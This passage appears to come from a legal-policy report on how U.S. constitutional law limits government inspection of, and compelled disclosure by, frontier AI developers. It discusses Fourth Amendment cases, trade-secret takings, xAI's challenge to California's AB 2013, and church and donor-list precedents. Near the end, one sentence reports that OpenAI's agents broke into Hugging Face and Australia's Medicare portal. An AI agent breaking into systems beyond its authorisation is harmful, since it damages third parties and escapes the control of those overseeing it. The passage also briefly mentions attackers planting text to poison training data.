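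Judge Colleen McMahon rejected Wheely's challenge on 10 April 2026, basing her Fourth Amendment ruling on two grounds. First, she found that the for-hire car industry was closely regulated and that the rule limited officials' discretion by fixing in advance what companies had to report, and when. Second, she held that companies could get precompliance review by challenging the rule in state court, without paying penalties while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that she also rejected Wheely's claims under the First Amendment and a federal law on stored communications.

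The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Wheely's appeal, calls the second ground circular. Precompliance review normally lets a company argue that a particular demand is excessive. This rule requires every record forever, so the company can only argue that the rule itself is unconstitutional. That argument would always fail if the chance to make it were enough to satisfy the Constitution.

The city does have a precedent from 2025, when the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing Wheely's case, accepted the same state-court procedure for landlords who had to hand over rental information. But those landlords could challenge the scope of the demands made on them, which is harder when one rule sets the scope for everyone.

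The Chamber's arguments about necessity are stronger. The city could measure driver fatigue from the length of each trip without knowing where the passenger got out. It could investigate complaints by requiring companies to keep their records and then subpoenaing the relevant ones. Companies don't have to send the data until the end of the following month, so the city can't use the feed to respond quickly to a crash.

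The judge and the Chamber emphasise different measures of intrusion. A fixed feed leaves officials almost no discretion, but its scope is wide and it has no time limit. *Burger* requires a law to control all three, so being predictable shouldn't be enough for a feed to pass. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, and no ruling has been reported since.

### When the records belong to customers

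Many of a developer's logs contain information about its customers, who have their own privacy interests. American courts long held that people who give information to a company lose most of their Fourth Amendment protection for it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for records of a mobile phone's location over days or months. It held that the police had conducted a search when they obtained these records, even though the records belonged to the phone company.

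*Chatrie v. United States* went further. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a certain time. On 29 June 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that obtaining this data from Google was a search, even though the data covered only a short period. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Court left open whether the police had acted unlawfully and sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the search was reasonable, which depends largely on whether the warrant was valid (Stevens & Lee, *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*).

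Both cases concerned phone locations and the police, so neither directly decides whether an AI regulator may collect chatbot conversations. The argument for extending them to these conversations is strong, because people tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and this can reveal more than an hour of location data. A regulator would reply that it is checking the developer, not investigating the customer. That reply is more convincing if the regulator can't identify the customers or pass their conversations to the police.

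*Wheely*, which the judge decided before *Chatrie*, involves the same dispute. The advocacy group S.T.O.P. argues that the exception for closely regulated industries lets officials inspect businesses but not collect records of the public's movements in bulk. The passengers never chose to enter a regulated trade, so the usual reason for the exception doesn't apply to them.

Removing names from records may not be enough to protect the people in them. In 2014 New York City released records of 173 million taxi trips after a public-records request. Researchers identified some passengers by comparing the data with photographs and gossip blogs, and one analyst traced a ride by the actor Bradley Cooper, including the fare.

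The legality of monitoring computing power is likely to depend on how much the monitoring reveals. If a law required cloud companies to report only the name and total usage of any customer who exceeded a set amount of computing power, the report would reveal little about the customer's work. Requiring them to report what the customer's programs were doing as well could expose source code, training data and private conversations, and would give the customer a much stronger claim under *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

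Encryption strengthens that claim. If a customer encrypts its data so that the cloud company can't read it, the government can't easily argue that the customer shared the contents with the company. An order to hand over the key, or to read the data before encryption, would look more like a search of the customer's own files. A monitor that reported only whether a training run had exceeded a limit would reveal far less, but the government would still need legal authority to install it.

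### Four possible AI laws

The table applies these rules to four imagined federal laws. The predictions are uncertain, especially for the last two, because no court has ruled on an inspection law written for frontier AI.

| Imagined law | Without closely regulated status | With closely regulated status |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena for safety test results | Probably stands, with court review before any penalty | Probably stands |
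| Unannounced laboratory visit without a warrant | Probably falls | Could stand with fixed limits like those for mines |
| Resident inspector | Probably falls without consent | Uncertain; depends on limits to the inspector's access |
| Live feed of training and deployment logs | A narrow training feed might stand; customers' conversations probably need a warrant | A training feed probably stands; conversations remain doubtful |

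A regulator could subpoena the results of every dangerous-capability test a developer ran on a named model before release. Under *Morton Salt*, the regulator wouldn't have to suspect a breach, so it could ask every developer for the same records. It would have to define the tests and the period clearly. A demand for "all safety information" might be too vague, and a demand for all of OpenAI's past logs could be excessive if a register of incidents would give the regulator what it needs. The Fourth Amendment would rarely stop a well-drafted subpoena, though the company might still raise trade-secret or free-speech claims.

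A law that let inspectors enter a laboratory without a warrant whenever they liked would have the same fault as the one in *Barlow's*. Congress could fix this and still allow unannounced visits by requiring inspectors to ask a judge privately for an administrative warrant. They would have to show that a random draw had selected the laboratory or that they had evidence of a violation. The warrant would name the rooms and systems they could examine. A warrant to check model security, for instance, could cover access controls and permission lists but not unrelated research.

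An administrative warrant suits a visit of limited length. A resident inspector, who works inside a company every day, has no obvious stopping point and will inevitably see things unrelated to the commitment being checked. The government would therefore need either the company's consent or the exception for closely regulated industries. Even with the exception, *Burger* would require limits on the inspector's scope and discretion, such as a list of meetings the inspector may attend and a rule against searching staff messages without a stated reason.

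Commercial fishing offers a partial comparison. Boston 25 News' *Supreme Court to decide whether to hear Maine lobsterman's challenge* notes that many American fishing boats already carry human observers, and that lawsuits against monitoring at sea have had mixed results. But an observer on a fishing boat sees a small crew and its catch, while an inspector at an AI company might see the plans of its whole research staff, so the comparison better supports giving AI inspectors a narrow job than letting them go anywhere.

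**A live feed of logs.** Training logs need to be separated from other logs. A feed from training could contain only the amount of computing power in use, the model's identifier and the results of required tests. Such a feed would resemble the reports in *Morton Salt*, and the reasoning in *Thompson* and in Judge McMahon's ruling would help the government defend it. It would be even easier to defend if it ended when the training run did and if a developer could ask a court to narrow it.

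Deployment logs are different because they contain customers' conversations. The government could ask for daily counts of blocked requests and confirmed incidents, and subpoena individual records when a count looked suspicious. If it demanded every conversation, it would face Fourth Amendment claims from customers and perhaps a First Amendment claim from the developer. The Daily Record's *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional, appeals court rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Second Circuit struck down, on First Amendment grounds, a New York City law that made delivery apps share customers' details with restaurants.

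### Licences and consent

Congress could require a licence to train the most powerful models and make inspections a condition of holding it. A licence would mainly help if it came with detailed operating standards and inspection rules, because these make it more plausible that the industry is closely regulated and that the company knew what to expect. It would help less without them. Los Angeles hotels had licences, but the Supreme Court still held that police couldn't demand their registers without precompliance review. Thompson needed a permit to fish, and the First Circuit still tested the tracker against *Burger*.

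Officials don't need a warrant to enter a business whose owner has freely let them in. OpenAI's agreement to let federal testers examine its models therefore poses little constitutional difficulty, and a similar agreement could allow visits or even a resident inspector. The company could limit the inspector to certain teams or records, and it could end the arrangement unless it had signed a binding contract. But its consent might not waive its customers' rights.

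Consent carries less legal weight if the government obtains it by threat. Anthropic offered officials earlier access to its models while an export order was keeping two of them off the market. If an agency had demanded entry to its laboratories under the same pressure, a court might well have asked whether the company was free to refuse.

The government has more freedom to inspect when it is offering a benefit. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed officials to stop welfare payments to people who refused home visits from caseworkers. Justia calls the case "curious" and finds its reasoning unclear, so the case is a weak basis for a broad inspection programme. But it does suggest that the government could require developers who want federal contracts to accept inspections. A developer that didn't sell to the government could decline, and officials would then have to rely on subpoenas and warrants.

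## Trade secrets and compelled disclosure

A demand for records that satisfies the Fourth Amendment can still break other constitutional rules, depending partly on who can read the records. Competitors can't read test results that a developer sends to a regulator in confidence, but a law that makes the developer post them on its website permanently destroys the secret. People often call both "disclosure", but they raise different legal problems. Publication can violate the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Either kind of disclosure can violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak.

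### Why AI developers rely on trade secrets

Under federal and California law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. xAI, Elon Musk's company that makes the Grok models, describes its steps in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It says its employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets their project needs, for as long as the project needs them.

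Copyright and patents are poorly suited to protecting AI, as Micah Musser explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026). Copyright requires a human author, but a model's weights come from a mathematical training process. A patent requires an invention specific enough to define and can't cover an abstract idea, such as a description of a new model architecture. Much of the progress in AI comes from better data selection, large-scale computing and technical know-how, which only trade secret law protects.

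Once a law makes a trade secret public, any competitor may use it. A patent, by contrast, lets an inventor publish an invention and still stop others from using it for a fixed period. Partial disclosure can also do damage. If attackers learn where a developer collects its data, they can plant manipulated text there to make future models misbehave.

Much of what a verifier needs falls outside the definition of a trade secret. The date of a safety test, or the fact that a company skipped one, may embarrass the company but would rarely help a competitor build a better model. A developer has a stronger claim to protect its test questions, its methods for drawing out a model's capabilities, and the details of an unreleased model.

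### When publication is a taking

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets as property. To sell a pesticide, companies had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit data about it. The EPA wanted to use Monsanto's data to approve competitors' products. The Court held that the agency owed Monsanto compensation for using data submitted while the statute promised secrecy. It found no taking for data submitted when the statute made no such promise, because Monsanto couldn't reasonably have expected secrecy.

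*Monsanto* therefore applies when the government uses a secret as well as when it publishes one. A regulator that promised confidentiality could owe compensation if it used the developer's report to help a rival, even if it never published the report.

Courts decide in two stages whether a regulation takes property. They first ask whether it eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property, which lawyers call a total wipeout. If not, they weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978):

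- how much of the property's economic value the owner lost
- whether the regulation upset reasonable expectations on which the owner had based its investments
- whether the "character" of the government's action resembles an ordinary seizure of property

Musser says the meaning of the third factor is often mysterious. The second factor depends heavily on timing, so a developer has a better claim if it created a training method before a law required publishing it.

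Musser knows of only one case in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit rejected a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought the law was a total taking because publication ends trade secret protection completely. The other thought the total taking rule applied only to land, but that the law failed the *Penn Central* test.

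The first judge would treat every law that forces a company to publish a real trade secret as a taking, however much the public benefits. But the second judge's approach leaves room to weigh the benefit, so a state could more easily defend making a company publish a serious danger than a recipe. A tobacco company can keep making cigarettes after its formula becomes public, just as a developer can keep using a published training method. Whether the company still has anything of value depends on whether its property is the formula or the formula's secrecy.

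### Musser's advice to legislators

Musser argues that AI regulation is likely to conflict with the Takings Clause, because AI companies depend on secrecy and legislators who can't agree on substantive safety rules often require transparency instead. Most current proposals would require only general information, so they probably don't threaten trade secrets, but he expects some later ones to require more detail. There are too few cases to predict how courts will rule, so he presents his four suggestions as ways to reduce legal risk.

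His first suggestion is to use disclosure less and set more performance standards. A law could require a model to meet a numerical limit without making the developer publish how the model meets it. Someone would still have to check the result, but a regulator could do so in confidence.

Musser also suggests that legislators make the rules on secrecy clear from the start. If a developer has to submit information in return for a benefit, such as a licence to operate a model, the law could omit any promise to keep the information secret. *Monsanto* suggests that the developer would then have a weaker claim if the government later published it.

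He thinks letting companies claim compensation may be the most important way to protect the statute itself. Massachusetts gave the tobacco companies no way to claim it. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court approved a system in which companies first went to arbitration over the value of their data. Arbitration would make a court less likely to strike down the whole law, though the government might have to pay a large sum for a valuable secret.

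Governments should be ready to defend disclosure laws in court. Governments don't always have to pay for property taken in an emergency, and states traditionally have more freedom to regulate property to protect public health. According to Musser, requirements to report safety tests arguably fit these principles. The public-health argument is stronger for routine reports, because a duty to report on every new model is hard to describe as an emergency response.

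### The objection from unconstitutional conditions

Scholars disagree about whether Musser's second suggestion would work. Some think a company has no takings claim if the government never promised secrecy. Others reply that the government can't make a company surrender its property rights to get a licence, citing the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits the government's power to offer a benefit in exchange for giving up a constitutional right.

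Whether the government can require a company to disclose trade secrets without compensation as a condition of selling a product depends partly on whether permission to sell is a government benefit. In *Monsanto* the Court treated pesticide registration as one. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) it held that the government couldn't require growers to give up part of their raisin crops without payment as a condition of selling raisins. The Court said that selling produce is not a special government benefit, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides.

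A licence to release a model that can carry out major cyberattacks looks more like the pesticide registration, while a licence to offer an ordinary chatbot looks more like permission to sell raisins. The type of information demanded also matters, because test results about a danger are more closely connected to the reason for the licence than the developer's training recipe is. Declining to promise secrecy is therefore most likely to work in a narrow licensing scheme that asks for evidence of danger. It would help less with a general publication law like California's, which doesn't offer developers a licence in return.

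### Reports of fact and reports of opinion

A company can also object that a reporting law makes it say something against its will. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use, including strict scrutiny and the intermediate *Central Hudson* test. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates the content of speech. It requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive it. For commercial speech, courts may instead use *Central Hudson*, which requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest without demanding more than necessary.

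The test that is easiest for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertising. It allows required disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to the government's interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts that apply *Zauderer* uphold most disclosure laws, but some judges and businesses want to limit it to laws that prevent consumer deception.

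In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made *Zauderer* harder to use. California had required crisis pregnancy centres, which oppose abortion, to tell clients about state services that included abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply because abortion is a controversial topic, which means that even an accurate disclosure can fail the test.

Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 involve disclosures that are closer to AI safety reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, California had required social media companies to report how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement because it made companies address politically contested topics in categories the state had chosen. But the judges suggested that a law could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

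*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law that required online services to report how their products might harm children and what they would do about it. The Ninth Circuit blocked this requirement under strict scrutiny too, because it made businesses "opine on" the risk of children seeing harmful content. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the law again in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

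The reports in *NetChoice* would have gone to the state in confidence, but the Ninth Circuit still applied the First Amendment. The Supreme Court had already applied it to charities' confidential donor lists. Keeping a report confidential therefore protects a company's trade secrets, but requiring the report may still violate the First Amendment.

Requiring a developer to disclose how many questions about biological weapons a model answered correctly compels it to state a fact, while requiring it to say whether the model poses an unacceptable risk to humanity compels an opinion on a disputed subject. Even a scientific dispute can lead courts to reject a disclosure requirement. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about mobile phone radiation in 2019, but courts later struck down cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger.

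California's SB 53 requires AI developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state could probably defend the first requirement more easily than the second. But the assessments help people decide whether to use a model, so a court might treat them as commercial speech.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013 concerns training data rather than safety evaluations, but it is an early test of how courts will treat AI disclosure laws. It requires anyone who makes a generative AI system publicly available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of its training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources and approximate size, how the developer cleaned it, and whether it contains personal or copyrighted material. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers models released since January 2022.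 It exempts military systems available only to federal bodies and systems used only for security or for operating aircraft.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and published a brief general summary the next day. It feared that California would demand more, and asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

xAI first claims that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets. Competitors who learned which sources it used could acquire the same data. In its motion, xAI argues that the law is automatically a taking because it destroys the owner's right to exclude others. Alternatively, it argues that the law fails the *Penn Central* test because xAI started developing its models in 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, and expected existing law to protect its secrets. California also offers no way to claim compensation.

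xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by dictating what it must say and by favouring some viewpoints through its exemptions. It cites a legislative analysis that described the law as a way to identify and reduce bias. It also argues that consumers care how well a model works and learn little from facts about its data. xAI calls the law unconstitutionally vague because a developer can't tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages.

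On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. California had argued that xAI couldn't sue, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The judge disagreed, because xAI had complied only in part and the state hadn't ruled out enforcing the law against it.

On the takings claim, the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but xAI hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company may hesitate to describe a secret in court, but xAI's own motion cites a court order that protected OpenAI's training data during litigation.

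The speech claim came closer to succeeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of this part of the ruling. Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech because it helps people choose between models. He also found that the language about bias came from a supporter of the bill, and that nothing in the law was meant to control what models say. He applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and left open whether the law requires more disclosure than necessary. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning this claim but hadn't shown that it was likely to win.

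He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage, partly because xAI used the word "dataset" easily throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that the company called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom". In July, California's attorney general described the summaries as "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November, and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

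*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court hadn't published a decision by 28 November. Developers must comply with AB 2013 in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so the main constitutional claims will remain open whichever side wins.

OpenAI and Anthropic had posted summaries of their training data by January. OpenAI's summary names broad sources such as public material, partnerships and user data. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that if California accepts these general statements, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would reveal its trade secrets.

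*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) defends AB 2013 as the equivalent of an ingredient label. The comparison works for a list of broad sources, but it would be weaker if California demanded exact proportions and data-cleaning methods, which would be closer to the tobacco formulas in *Reilly*. The state's best defence is therefore that the law requires little detail, but this also limits what the summaries can verify. An illustrator could read OpenAI's summary without learning whether the company had trained on a particular drawing.

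### Three ways to report the same tests

Suppose Congress required every frontier developer to report its tests for dangerous biological knowledge before releasing a model. Congress could require a public summary, a full public report, or a confidential full report with a public summary. The table assumes that the public summary gives the model's version, test dates, type of test and overall result, and that the full report adds the questions, answers and methods.

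| Version | Risk of a taking | Risk under the First Amendment | What others could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Low | Low if it asks only for facts | Whether the developer published it on time and contradicted itself |
| Full public report | High where it reveals real trade secrets | Higher, because less disclosure might serve the same aim | Outside experts could check the methods and repeat tests on the released model |
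| Confidential full report and public summary | Low while the regulator keeps its promises about secrecy and use | Depends on whether either document demands opinions | The regulator could check the results and the accuracy of the summary |

**A public summary** is the easiest form of disclosure to defend legally. A court applying *Central Hudson* would probably allow it, since the results help customers judge a product. But readers would have to trust the developer, as they do with its other public documents, unless the state obtained the unredacted version that a law like SB 53 requires large developers to keep.

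A full public report would let independent scientists look for weak methods and results that the summary left out. It would also expose the test questions to criminals and to developers who might train their models on them. A developer could claim compensation if the report revealed a valuable testing method. It could also argue under *Central Hudson* that the confidential version shows Congress demanded more publication than necessary. The government would have to explain what public scrutiny could achieve that a regulator couldn't. It might argue that officials lack the expertise to find every mistake, or that they have become too close to the company.

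A confidential full report with a public summary gives the regulator most of the evidence without exposing the developer's trade secrets. To avoid the dispute in *Monsanto*, the law should state what the agency may publish and how it may use the rest. The government could promise to keep test questions and methods secret but allow the agency to publish a result that revealed an immediate danger. A developer would then know about the exception before submitting its report. An absolute promise of secrecy might encourage developers to be more candid, but it would give them a stronger claim to compensation if the government later had to break it.

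The law would also need to avoid the fault in *NetChoice*. It could require test records and any risk assessment the developer had already written for its own release decision, without making the company write a new opinion for the government. The judges' remarks in *X Corp.* about existing policies offer some support for this approach, but the court didn't decide whether a state can demand internal risk assessments.

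Congress would still have to choose whether the developer or the regulator writes the public summary. The regulator could check a developer's summary against the full report. Having the regulator write it would avoid forcing the developer to make that public statement, but an official in a dispute with the company could make an ordinary result sound alarming. Letting the developer correct errors and identify trade secrets before publication would reduce that risk.

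## Limits on monitoring churches and charities

A regulator can keep a company's trade secrets confidential and still gain power over the company by watching it for years. American courts have considered that harm mostly in cases about churches and charities. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the Supreme Court could strike down a law because enforcing it would require officials to be regularly present in religious schools, even if no official had misbehaved. The Court has since abandoned that test. Its rulings on charities' donor lists still stand, and it added to them in April 2026.

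### Why continuing surveillance counted as a harm

The First Amendment bars any law "respecting an establishment of religion". In *Walz v. Tax Commission of the City of New York* (1970), a property owner argued before the Supreme Court that New York's property tax exemption for churches broke this rule by making other taxpayers support religion. The Court upheld the exemption after asking whether it caused "an excessive government entanglement with religion" and whether it called for "official and continuing surveillance". Taxing churches would have entangled the state more, because officials would have had to value church property and foreclose on churches that didn't pay.

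The Court also avoided justifying the exemption by churches' charitable work. That justification would have required officials to judge how much good each church did, producing "a kind of continuing day-to-day relationship" between church and government. The amount of monitoring thus depended on which condition the state chose to enforce, as it does with AI safety commitments.

In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the Supreme Court made this concern a reason to strike laws down. Rhode Island added up to 15% to the salaries of some private school teachers, and about 250 applied, all of them at Catholic schools. Pennsylvania reimbursed private schools for teaching subjects such as mathematics and physical science. Both states paid only for non-religious teaching. The Court accepted the states' motives and didn't assume that any teacher would cheat. But it thought a devout teacher in a church school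 would find it hard to stay neutral, so the state could be certain only by watching continually. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote, "Unlike a book, a teacher cannot be inspected once." Officials might also have to go through a school's accounts to separate religious spending from the rest.

The states couldn't solve the problem by checking less, because public money might then have paid for religious teaching, which the Constitution also forbade.

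On the same day, in *Tilton v. Richardson*, the Supreme Court allowed federal construction grants to four Catholic colleges in Connecticut. The colleges had to keep worship and religious teaching out of the new buildings, and federal officials enforced this mainly through on-site inspections. Burger, writing for four of the nine justices, thought college students were harder to indoctrinate than schoolchildren and pointed out that a library, unlike a teacher, is religiously neutral. The government also paid only once and did no annual audits. Burger called an inspection of how a college used its building "a minimal contact".

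Justice William Douglas objected in dissent that officials would have to keep checking each building for its useful life. He had a point, especially as the Court had just struck down a clause that would have ended the restriction after 20 years. Monitoring under *Tilton* could therefore last for decades, as it could have under *Lemon*. The two cases differed more in how intrusive the monitoring had to be, because an inspector can see whether a college has turned its library into a chapel without listening to lessons.

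### How the entanglement test ended

New York City used federal money to send public school teachers into religious schools to give remedial lessons to children from poor families. To keep religion out of these lessons, the city supplied the materials, removed religious objects from the classrooms and had supervisors monitor the teaching. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Aguilar v. Felton*, five of the nine justices held that this monitoring itself created excessive entanglement between church and state, which made it unconstitutional. The official summary of the Supreme Court's *Aguilar v. Felton* (1985) refers to "a permanent and pervasive state presence" in the schools.

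After the ruling, public teachers had to teach these children outside their schools, often in vans parked nearby. According to a statement quoted by Education Week (1997), the vans and other arrangements cost hundreds of millions of dollars over 12 years.

In *Agostini v. Felton* (1997), the Court overruled *Aguilar*, again by five votes to four. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Agostini v. Felton* explains that the majority rejected *Aguilar*'s presumption that the programme would involve the government in religious teaching. If public teachers could be trusted to follow their instructions, the city no longer needed pervasive monitoring. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, found that unannounced monthly visits by supervisors did not create excessive entanglement.

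In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the Court dropped the rest of the *Lemon* test and told judges to look instead at historical practices and understandings. A church would therefore struggle to win a case today by citing *Lemon*, and an AI company could never have relied on it, since it isn't a religious body. The entanglement cases are still useful because they show how judges reasoned about open-ended oversight, which rarely came up in cases about single business inspections.

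### Donor lists in California

The First Amendment also protects people who join together to support a cause, religious or not. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), Alabama demanded the names of the civil rights organisation's members in the state. Members whose names had become public before had lost jobs and received threats. The Court held that the state couldn't have the list, because people would be afraid to join if officials could learn their names.

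Decades later, California made charities that raised money there submit Schedule B, a confidential federal tax form that names their major donors. The state wanted to use it to detect fraud. Officials might grow suspicious, for example, if a charity spent unusually large sums through a donor's business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules California may not force Koch-backed charity to reveal its big donors* (2021). That article says the rule covered 120,000 charities, while Howe (2021), in *Divided court invalidates California donor disclosure rules*, gives the Court's figure of "nearly all" of 60,000.

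Two conservative groups refused to comply and sued. After hearing evidence from California officials, the trial court found that the state rarely used the forms to audit or investigate charities and could get the same information elsewhere when it needed to, as the Supreme Court recounts in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). The trial court also found no concrete case in which having the form before an investigation began had helped the state.

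The state also failed to keep the forms secret. An opinion piece from the Cato Institute, relying on a brief by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), says that nearly 1,800 confidential forms were available on the state's website, some since at least 2012. An expert for one of the groups found he could open all 350,000 of the registry's confidential documents, one at a time, by changing a digit in the web address. These figures come from opponents of the rule, but they make it hard to accept the Ninth Circuit's view, when it upheld the rule in 2018, that the risk of accidental disclosure was "slight" (Justia, *Americans for Prosperity v. Becerra*, 2018).

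The Supreme Court struck the rule down by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and an important government interest. The state doesn't have to choose the least restrictive method, but it must tailor the demand narrowly to the problem. Roberts agreed that preventing charity fraud was important, but he rejected the rule because of a "dramatic mismatch" between that aim and collecting donors' names from almost every charity in the state, most of which nobody suspected of wrongdoing. Charities must still file the same form with the federal tax authorities, according to Steptoe's *Supreme Court strikes down California donor disclosure rules for charities*.

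### A subpoena for one charity's donors

California could have asked for donor information only when it was investigating a particular charity. New Jersey did something like this when it used its consumer protection laws to investigate First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious group that opposes abortion. Religion Clause's *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general demanded donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers. He wanted to contact a sample of donors to find out whether they had wrongly believed the group provided abortions.

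On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for First Choice, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026). It held that the group had standing, meaning an injury sufficient to sue in federal court. *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026) explains that the subpoena injured the group before any court enforced it, because the demand would deter donors. The Court wrote that such a demand is "enough to discourage reasonable individuals from associating with a group", as quoted in Daily Citizen's *SCOTUS Ruling Protects Pregnancy Resource Centers and Donor Privacy*. The ACLU, which supports abortion rights, had backed First Choice's First Amendment concerns, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center raising 1st Amendment fears*.

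The ruling settled only whether First Choice could sue. News From The States overstated it by reporting that the justices had found that the subpoena "unconstitutionally chilled" the group's rights. The case went back to the trial court, where New Jersey can still argue that it needed the donors' names. That argument may be weak because the state wanted to speak to only a sample of donors. It could have asked First Choice to forward a voluntary questionnaire to donors chosen at random.

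### When a regulator punishes a view

An official who can see a company's records can also use their contents to threaten it. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who led New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's new AI office. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, her department was investigating insurance policies linked to the National Rifle Association (NRA), some of which broke state law. The NRA alleged that Vullo told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups.

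The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if the NRA's account was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten a company with enforcement to punish the group's speech. It made no difference that some of the insurance violations were real. The Court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, so it did not decide whether the NRA's account was true.

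This matters for verification because an inspector who looks closely at any large company will probably find some violations. The inspector must then decide which ones to pursue, and people outside the agency may not know why the others weren't pursued.

### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

The most important reason not to compare a frontier developer with a church or a charity is that AI products can harm people who never chose to deal with the company. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal, and a charity's donor list can't cause similar harm. Even at the height of the entanglement doctrine, *Lemon* described fire inspections and building rules as "necessary and permissible contacts" between the state and religious schools. Checking whether a model can carry out a cyberattack is more like a fire inspection than like an official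 monitoring a lesson for religious content.

The entanglement cases also differ in who complained. Taxpayers brought *Lemon*, while the schools wanted the money, and seven of them were defendants. The doctrine protected the separation of church and state at least as much as it protected schools from inspectors. The donor cases protect people who may suffer for supporting a cause, but most of a developer's customers and investors are buying a product or hoping for a profit, and few would face threats if their names were disclosed.

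The comparison is closer for some of a developer's records. If a regulator demanded the names of all employees who had spoken to a union, a campaign group or a critic of the government, those employees could make much the same argument as the NAACP's members. An official who reviewed how a model answers questions about abortion or the president would be judging the content of speech, the same problem that made classroom surveillance troubling. Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers, but regulators can enforce a law on dangerous capabilities without collecting answers on subjects like these.

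Even where the Constitution doesn't require it, legislators can draw on these cases when they consider oversight of the rest of a developer's records. They can ask whether the oversight is continuous, whether officials collect only what they need, and whether officials can use their access to pressure the developer.

Continuous oversight is easier to justify when it is shallow. Requiring a developer to report a monthly figure for computing power resembles the building checks in *Tilton*, while having an official read staff messages every day is closer to the classroom surveillance the justices feared in *Lemon*. Under *Agostini*, the need for monitoring also depends on how far the government can trust the people it monitors. But the Court was trusting public employees who gained nothing by breaking the rules, whereas a developer may gain a great deal by launching early. A regulator that escalates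 its checks could reserve continuous monitoring for developers that had concealed something, and set an end date for it.

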